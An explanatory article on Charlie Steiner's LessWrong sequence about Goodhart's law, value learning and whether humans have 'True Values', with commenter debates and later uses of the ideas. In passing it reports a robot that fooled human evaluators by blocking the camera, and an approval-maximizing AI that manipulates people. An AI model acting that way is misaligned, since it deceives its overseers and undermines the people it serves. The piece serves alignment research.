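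The new standard makes a difference if the AI selects on the average of A and B. By symmetry, an option with an average of 4 has an expected score of 4 on each model, so there is no shortfall on either. The average has variance 1.5 and its covariance with C is 1, so the expected value of C is 4/1.5, or about 2.7. For anyone who takes C to be the true goal, the AI has overestimated by about 1.3. Under Relative Goodhart, this counts as an overestimate only if the AI left out a third reasonable model. If that model is also C plus independent noise, its expected score is about 2.7 as well.

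The extremal case works the same way. Treat the earlier proxy x and goal x + 2y as rival models of what someone wants. While y stays at 10, the models differ by a constant 20 and rank all options identically. Once x passes 10 and starts to use up the resources for y, each further unit of x raises the first model's rating by 1 and lowers the second's by 1. An AI that compares the models can detect this disagreement even if it doesn't know which model is right. But somebody must already have thought of the second model, and in the original example nobody had noticed that y mattered.

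Steiner notes that the regressional and extremal mechanisms simplify the same mathematics, and that the regressional version simplifies it more because it assumes well-behaved noise. He also points out that when one model describes a preference in finer detail than another, an AI may be able to change something in the detailed model without changing anything in the coarser one. For example, it might give someone the taste of sugar by stimulating a nerve. This would count as a success under a model of momentary sensations, but not under a model in which the person enjoys having dessert with friends.

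The translation keeps the mathematics the same but changes what counts as failure. Steiner admits that this may look "boring or otiose". He considers it a "huge opportunity" because nobody can measure how far a model is from unknown True Values, but "nothing there is unknowable" when models are compared with each other. He is right that an AI can make these comparisons, at least for models it has and can put on a common scale. Deciding which models are reasonable enough to include still takes judgement, which Steiner expects people's meta-preferences to guide.

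### Many models or many preferences

A commenter on "Models Modeling Models" suggested that Steiner could drop the word "model" almost everywhere and say instead that a person has many preferences, which sometimes conflict, especially in unfamiliar situations. In the trolley problem, for example, diverting a runaway trolley saves several people but kills another, so a preference for saving lives conflicts with a preference against killing. The commenter called this a "subagent" view, in which a person is like a group of smaller agents with different aims.

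Steiner accepted the rewording but not the comparison with subagents. He agreed that people sometimes behave as though they contained several agents, as when they reward themselves for doing chores or hide temptations from themselves. But even a thermostat can be modelled in several ways, and those models don't bargain with one another. His two preferences in the trolley problem also wouldn't agree to push the lever one way for a while and then the other. He thought most people imagine a couple of dozen fairly distinct subagents, while he had in mind something like 10,000 overlapping models.

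The commenter replied that Steiner had missed the point. Steiner was asking how an AI would model what a person wants, while the commenter was asking what brain mechanisms produce human motivation, and they had reached parallel ideas. Steiner still didn't think the parallel was very deep.

Their disagreement bears on the main claim of the sequence. If conflicts between preferences come from identifiable mechanisms in the brain, neuroscience might provide a reason to prefer one way of describing a person over the others. Steiner would answer that no theory of wanting is privileged, but a successful theory of human motivation would make that view harder to defend.

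### Four standards for a design

Steiner says that "Goodhart: Endgame" offers a way to think about how value learners might misbehave, not a solution to the alignment problem. Engineers don't have to build an AI that compares thousands of explicit models. Similarly, physicists may calculate how a nuclear chain reaction depends on the concentration of uranium-235, but engineers can control a reactor with rods without changing that concentration.

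Steiner asks whether a design is sensitive to the broad range of human values, lets people express their meta-preferences, is cautious about taking the world into unfamiliar conditions, and avoids doing obviously bad things. He applies these standards to three approaches.

With costly supervision, people put extra effort into evaluations so that faking a good result is harder than achieving one. The dolphins' trainers, for example, could inspect the whole pool before handing over a fish. People can give feedback on almost anything, so with unlimited effort this approach would cover a broad range of values. They may be able to express less if they only judge plans that the AI proposes. How cautious the approach is depends on the supervisors, who will usually notice when something strange is happening but may miss unusual cases.

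Supervision also prevents obvious harm as long as people understand what the AI is doing, but that understanding is fragile. In "Deep RL From Human Preferences", people training a robot to grasp a ball approved when it merely put its hand between the ball and the camera. Tools for inspecting an AI's internal workings might help, but Steiner expects inspection to get harder as the AI's model of the world grows more complex. A tool that explains such a model must also learn how people want things explained, which brings back many of the problems of value learning. He is undecided about meta-preferences. Direct feedback might reduce the need for them by teaching the AI to interpret its reward sensibly, or the AI might do well without ever learning to reason about people the way they want it to.

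Proposals to limit an AI's side effects, its power or how hard it optimizes do best on caution. But an AI that avoids unfamiliar conditions can't easily "make renovations to the galaxy". The proposals also do little to prevent harm under familiar conditions, so designers would need to combine them with other methods. Steiner thinks this works badly for meta-preferences, because people can have preferences about how the whole AI operates. A designer can easily adjust the strength of a penalty on side effects, but that won't turn the method into a completely different one that people might prefer.

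Steiner gives his most favourable verdict to an AI that reproduces human patterns of thought but works faster, for longer and somewhat better. It would cover many human values, use human judgement to avoid extremes, and let people express a limited but perhaps crucial set of meta-preferences. It would also avoid obvious harm better than people do, which he admits is "not a ringing endorsement". He assumes that somebody has already solved the hard problem of copying human reasoning. Designers might also have to choose between a competitive AI and one that still thinks like a person, because greatly enhancing the copied reasoning could produce behaviour that no longer reflects human values.

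Steiner argues that humans have no utility function to put into the machine, although this approach might seem to put one there. Steiner also argues that deciding what counts as "better" reasoning requires meta-preferences.

Steiner emphasizes caution partly because he thinks people would not miss out on an "indescribable heavenworld" by staying within the domain of validity. Outside it, in strange situations where models of people's preferences disagree, he says the idea of human preferences breaks down, and he considers that bad.

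A commenter on "Goodhart: Endgame" suggested that people already trust their own future preferences in strange situations, and might trust an AI for similar reasons. Steiner wouldn't trust his own judgement in situations chosen to make it fail, and would want a trustworthy AI to examine such situations and avoid them. The commenter agreed about those cases but pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, particularly when people want AI to invent new technologies. Steiner's standards favour caution but don't determine which unfamiliar option an AI should choose.

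### What Steiner owed to Armstrong and left unsolved

The same commenter asked how the sequence compared with Armstrong's work. Steiner replied that its main ideas were more Armstrong's than his own. Armstrong also held that human preferences are underdefined, that this explains a less obvious part of Goodhart's law, and that people can still choose an interpretation that seems good to them. "Models Modeling Models" credits Armstrong with describing Goodhart's law as "model splintering" for values, meaning that concepts that work well in familiar conditions fail in new ones.

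Steiner thought the main difference was that he avoided the word "utility", which he recalled not using at all. The present text does mention a human utility function, but to deny that it exists. He was also less interested than Armstrong in building imperfect models of people with existing tools, and more interested in new techniques that would let an AI learn the whole structure of such models. The commenter thought Armstrong wanted to end up with a utility function because an agent that maximizes one has no reason, on reflection, to change its goals. Steiner's proposal lacks that guarantee, since a value learner that revises its methods to suit people's meta-preferences may keep changing.

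Steiner's argument takes for granted several steps that he lists as unsolved problems. Nobody knows how to make an AI model people as agents, or find such models inside a larger model of the world. There is also no general way to compare preferences from models that use different concepts, as the dancing and sugar example requires. It is unclear how an AI should extract meta-preferences from its models of people and use them to change its own learning procedure, or how simple its initial state can be while still letting it work out that it should learn from humans.

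Steiner also asks what feedback the finished system will need from people and whether anyone can build the infrastructure to collect it. He asks whether an AI should plan using the models that contain people's values or only its own model of the world, and how it can remain consistent when its actions may alter the hardware it runs on. He thinks all these problems are very hard but not impossible, because an AI can now aim for anywhere in the "fuzzy blob" of values that observers could reasonably attribute to people, instead of having to hit one exact set.

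## 2021 to 2026: the rewrite, the objections and later use

Steiner told a commenter under the first post that he planned to refine the sequence in October 2021. On 20 August 2022, according to GreaterWrong, he announced "a very thorough edit-slash-rewrite" and apologised to everyone he had asked to wait for a quick edit.

The new text replaced the old one, but the posts kept their 2021 dates and their comments, some of which are about wording that Steiner has since removed. One commenter criticised his original list of five choices involved in inferring preferences, and the present version gives only two examples. It also includes a line from one of Steiner's early replies, that nobody has their values written in Fortran on the inside of their skull.

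In the announcement, Steiner summarized the restated law by writing that pushing the world to be extremely good according to one interpretation of human values "is often bad according to other interpretations". His example is a reluctant heroin addict. Two observers might agree on all the raw data, but one might say that the addict wants heroin and the other that the addict doesn't want it but can't resist the craving. An AI that optimized hard for the first interpretation would supply unlimited heroin, which would be a catastrophe according to the second.

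Steiner concludes that an AI should model people the way they want to be modelled, and calls this wish "itself a fact about our preferences". That fact is open to interpretation, as the smoker's preferences are. The smoker example seems clear only because describing the smoker as "reluctant" already assumes one interpretation.

### Whether True Values exist

The first commenter on the introduction did not see a big problem with preferences that vary with circumstances. They would prefer apples in the environment of early humans, Doritos today and, in some transhuman future, simulated wafers that trigger artificial bliss. An AI would only need to check which environment a person is in before feeding them. If it also controlled the environment, it could put the person in the one they like best. Someone's favourite environment might depend on where they already are, but the commenter thought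 this was no worse than preferring oranges while holding an apple and apples while holding an orange. Any theory of preference needs a way to handle such cycles.

Steiner replied that people don't have coherent preferences even within a single environment. The commenter's scheme builds a person's overall utility function from successively smaller ones, the smallest of which an AI infers directly from behaviour. Unless people act like rational maximizers at that lowest level, the original problem remains there. This reply succeeds because the addict has conflicting desires in one room on one afternoon, so sorting preferences by environment doesn't separate them. Steiner allowed that someone could still try to get better at inferring utility functions, provided they said what "better" meant.

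A second commenter made a more damaging objection. They took True Values to be the beliefs and desires that best fit a person in an agent-shaped model. No simple model fits a person perfectly, so they thought it obvious but uninteresting that True Values don't exist in that sense. It would be more interesting if no such model even came close, but the commenter thought the post hadn't argued for this. All five of Steiner's choices concerned the difficulty of finding good values for the model, which doesn't show that there are none.

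Steiner answered that he was mainly opposing the habit of assuming a utility function and grading an AI against it. The commenter replied that Steiner was still calling this approach wrong because it was hard to apply. Steiner said he needed to make his claim clearer. The rewrite states his denial outright, arguing that extracting values from a person always depends on a theory. But this doesn't fully answer the objection. A thermometer reading also depends on a theory of how mercury expands, yet that doesn't mean a room has no definite temperature. To answer it fully, Steiner needs several equally reasonable theories of wanting that disagree.

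"Goodhart: Endgame" contains his most direct attempt to show this. He calls his perspective "almost aggressively third-person". People may tell stories about what they value, but an outside observer should take a story seriously only if impersonal facts support it, and the same facts may support more than one story. Steiner then challenges anyone looking for True Values to say how their favourite procedure models people and why that way is good, and to compare it with some reasonable alternatives, which he offers to suggest. The test is fair, but it shifts the burden of proof. If nobody can defend one procedure over all others, that is evidence for Steiner's view, though people may not have found the right procedure yet.

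In a later exchange, Steiner offered two interpretations of his own driving. On one, he wants above all to survive, and driving is a mistake he makes because his culture treats it as normal and he has a poor feel for statistics. On the other, driving is reasonable and his goal is more complicated than survival. His opponent answered that there seems to be a fact about what a person wants overall, even if it is hard to predict. A superintelligent AI, the opponent argued, could presumably work it out at least as well as other people can. The opponent added that Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers only inference from behaviour, whereas an AI could also study brains and the evolutionary history that produced human desires.

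Steiner replied that an observer can use evolution to infer what people want only if the observer already knows what evolved creatures tend to want, and so has already interpreted some of them. He is right that such evidence can't remove the need for interpretation, but it may still reduce the number of reasonable interpretations, perhaps to a set whose members hardly differ. Steiner's case depends on how large the remaining set would be, which neither side showed.

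Researchers who study AI systems face a related difficulty, even though they can read every number inside the system. They can look for signs of goals in its behaviour or internal states, but some have argued that neither method objectively measures how goal-directed it is. If that is right, a complete scan of a human brain might not settle such questions either.

### Whether the problem gets worse without them

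The second commenter also suggested that Goodhart's law never needed True Values to exist. They regarded it as an impossibility result, and it helps to prove such a result under the assumptions most favorable to the other side. If an AI can't safely optimize a proxy even when people have definite values, it will presumably do no better when they don't. Steiner's reply didn't address this point.

One weakness in the argument is that the law isn't an impossibility result in that strong sense. Another LessWrong commenter, discussing the fragility of human values, pointed out that a proxy can be imperfect everywhere and still be safe. Suppose the proxy U never differs from the goal V by more than ε. Let x be the option that is best according to U, and y the option that is best according to V. Then

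V(x) ≥ U(x) − ε ≥ U(y) − ε ≥ V(y) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step uses the fact that x scores at least as high as y on U. If the proxy is never off by more than 1 point out of 100, maximizing it loses at most 2 points, so a disaster requires a large error somewhere the AI can reach.

The proof also works if U and V are two models of a person's preferences, measured on a common scale. Wherever the models agree to within ε, the best available option under one model scores within 2ε of the other model's best, as measured by that other model. This gives a precise reason for Steiner's advice to stay within the domain of validity, since no such limit applies outside it. Abandoning True Values does not automatically make matters worse, because an AI no longer has to match one exact function. The commenter was right in another respect, because designers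 lose their definition of success and must find a new one.

Steiner's opponent in the driving exchange went further, concluding that if there is no fact about what a person wants overall, there is no fact about whether an AI is aligned with that person, and so no alignment problem. Steiner responded by pointing to the sequence. Its best answer is that a question can have clear cases without a sharp boundary. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, yet some people are plainly bald. Similarly, an AI that kills everyone does badly on every reasonable model of what people want. But Steiner has to give up the assumption that any two AIs can be ranked by how well aligned they are. If one does better on some reasonable models and the other does better on the rest, there may be no answer to which is better aligned.

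Another commenter asked how V related to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Steiner replied that coherent extrapolated volition was not a utility function and was "mostly poetry". Yet in a research plan he wrote, he approvingly quoted Yudkowsky's description as a statement of what people want from superintelligent AI. The two remarks are compatible if the description states an aspiration without specifying how to compute it.

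### Looking for a clean definition

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, was more hopeful about finding an exact target. He used "True Name" for a mathematical definition that captures a concept well enough to hold up under heavy optimization. Steiner objected that human values are messy and that the method for picking them out would be too, because he sorts his own intuitions into "real values" and "mere biases" in a messy way.

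He also conceded that any satisfactory value learner can be evaluated as if it assigned people some set of True Values, given a background model of the world. This narrows the dispute over True Values, since he can accept that each method of value learning comes with its own V while denying that there is one V against which to judge all the methods.

Wentworth answered with the example of nails. The economic value of a nail is complicated, but a competitive market in which buyers track each maker's reputation will produce valuable nails, and economists have a clean mathematical account of such markets. He had also once thought biology inherently messy, and later decided he was wrong. He argued that things look messy until somebody finds the right concept. Steiner replied that nail revenue tracks nail quality only near present conditions, and would stop doing so if the factory owner became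 too clever or technology changed too much. Wentworth said his example was the whole market, not one factory's revenue, and that the mathematics also shows when the market will fail.

Steiner then illustrated the disagreement with a string of a billion binary digits that compresses to 100 million. On Wentworth's hypothesis, a few neat patterns explain most of the string and the rest is noise. Alternatively, a few simple rules might explain some of the string, somewhat less simple rules might explain more, and so on for as long as anyone kept looking. Or most of the compressed version might consist of large, interdependent programs whose output would change completely if a few digits were flipped. Wentworth thought the picture was basically right and added that whatever can't be compressed further is like random noise.

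Another commenter in this discussion sided with Steiner for a different reason. The commenter argued that an AI can't just act on a person's present preferences, even though they are easy to identify, because they are inconsistent, fail in unfamiliar situations and may even concern ghosts. If the AI instead did whatever the person would endorse in hindsight, it could brainwash the person into endorsing its actions. Deciding what the AI should do instead is a question about what ought to happen, and people will answer it using the same messy preferences. This argument is stronger than an appeal to messiness alone, because it would hold even if science fully explained how preferences form. The problem is less serious for Wentworth's markets, because economists had already agreed on what the market was supposed to deliver.

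### What Steiner and others did with it

Steiner applied the sequence to a proposal for finding people's goals by searching an AI's model of the world for objects that behave like agents. He called models that score highly for agency and explanatory power a great place to start, but said that people might not want an AI to model them that way. The AI would have to use what it learned about their preferences to revise its choice of model. It might then keep two models, an accurate one for planning and another that follows people's opinions about how they should be described. When someone asked whether the sequence formalised this process, Steiner said it did not, because any formula he could write would contain parameters that hid the hard problems.

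Steiner's research plan comes closer to a procedure. An AI would generate a huge variety of predictive models, each including some account of what people value, and score them by something like the sequence's measure of competence. People would label some experiences as good, and models that explained those labels would score higher. The AI would then look for people's preferences about how they are modelled. For instance, a model that treats a smoker as wanting cigarettes may predict the smoker's behaviour easily, but the smoker may want others to treat the cigarettes as an addiction. The AI would adjust its rules slightly to respect that wish and run the process again. Steiner marks several of these steps as "miracles", in the same sense as the sequence's "magic".

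The plan also gives a practical reason for the effort. An AI that maximizes approval on the assumption that people can't be manipulated will manipulate them constantly, because it will take high ratings for a deception as evidence that people love being deceived. To avoid this, the AI must set aside some of the preferences that people's behaviour reveals, which requires knowing which influences they object to.

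A reader of the plan tried discussing values with OpenAI's Codex. After listing things like exercise and dinner with his wife, he added that he liked watching a show before bed. Codex left the show out of its next summary and included it only when he complained. Steiner thought that an AI might initially treat some written statements as authoritative about people's preferences, but doubted that conversation was quite the right model. Language models now handle such exchanges easily and can adapt when a user asks to be understood in a certain way. But such a request doesn't change how developers turned people's judgements into training signals, and Steiner wanted people's meta-preferences to influence that step too.

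Roger Dearnaley, who had written the 2023 post "Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner", called the sequence excellent and thought it reached about the same conclusion as his own work. He thought an AI should study human values as a soft science, experiment cautiously, and not trust any model beyond the range in which evidence supports it. This matches Steiner's advice about caution, but the two are less alike on experiments. Steiner later wrote that ethics, unlike science, doesn't "hit back" when an AI is wrong. An AI could honestly mistake people's systematic flaws for things they value, and an experiment that ends in human approval can't detect this error, because people would approve of a result that exploited those flaws.

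In 2024 a LessWrong commenter cited the sequence in a long list of arguments against coherent extrapolated volition, alongside work by Armstrong, Christiano and others. A defender of the idea replied that someone with no coherent preferences shouldn't mind handing over all the money in their bank account. The commenter answered that they did have preferences, including for keeping their money, but said a clever enough trader could probably exploit inconsistencies among those preferences.

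Other participants accepted that extrapolation might have many possible results but denied that this was a fatal problem. One quoted a thought experiment in which 1,000 copies of Paul Christiano live together comfortably and discuss the future until a large majority agrees on a plan. Small changes to the setup might lead to very different plans, but a random one would still be far better than a universe of paperclips. This view is closer to Steiner's position than the first commenter's use of his ideas, since Steiner also thinks an AI can do well without a uniquely correct answer.

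The sequence has had a modest response. On 18 September 2026, the introduction had 48 points from readers' votes and 10 comments on GreaterWrong. The next three posts had 30, 20 and 28 points, with 2, 4 and 5 comments, and the announcement had 16 points and no comments. By comparison, Garrabrant's taxonomy had 237 points and 34 comments. On the Alignment Forum, which keeps a separate score, the five posts by Steiner had 22, 14, 12, 12 and 11 points on 30 January 2026, with 2 to 5 comments each.

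In December 2022 Steiner published a shorter statement of the idea, "Take 7: You should talk about 'the human's utility function' less", in which he called that phrase "junk food for alignment research". The piece, one of a series of brief opinion pieces, drew more discussion, with 50 points and 22 comments by 22 April 2026. Steiner has since said that he still endorses the sequence. In another discussion he remarked that the sequence had made it strange to speak of an "approximate value function", because there is nothing specific for the function to approximate.
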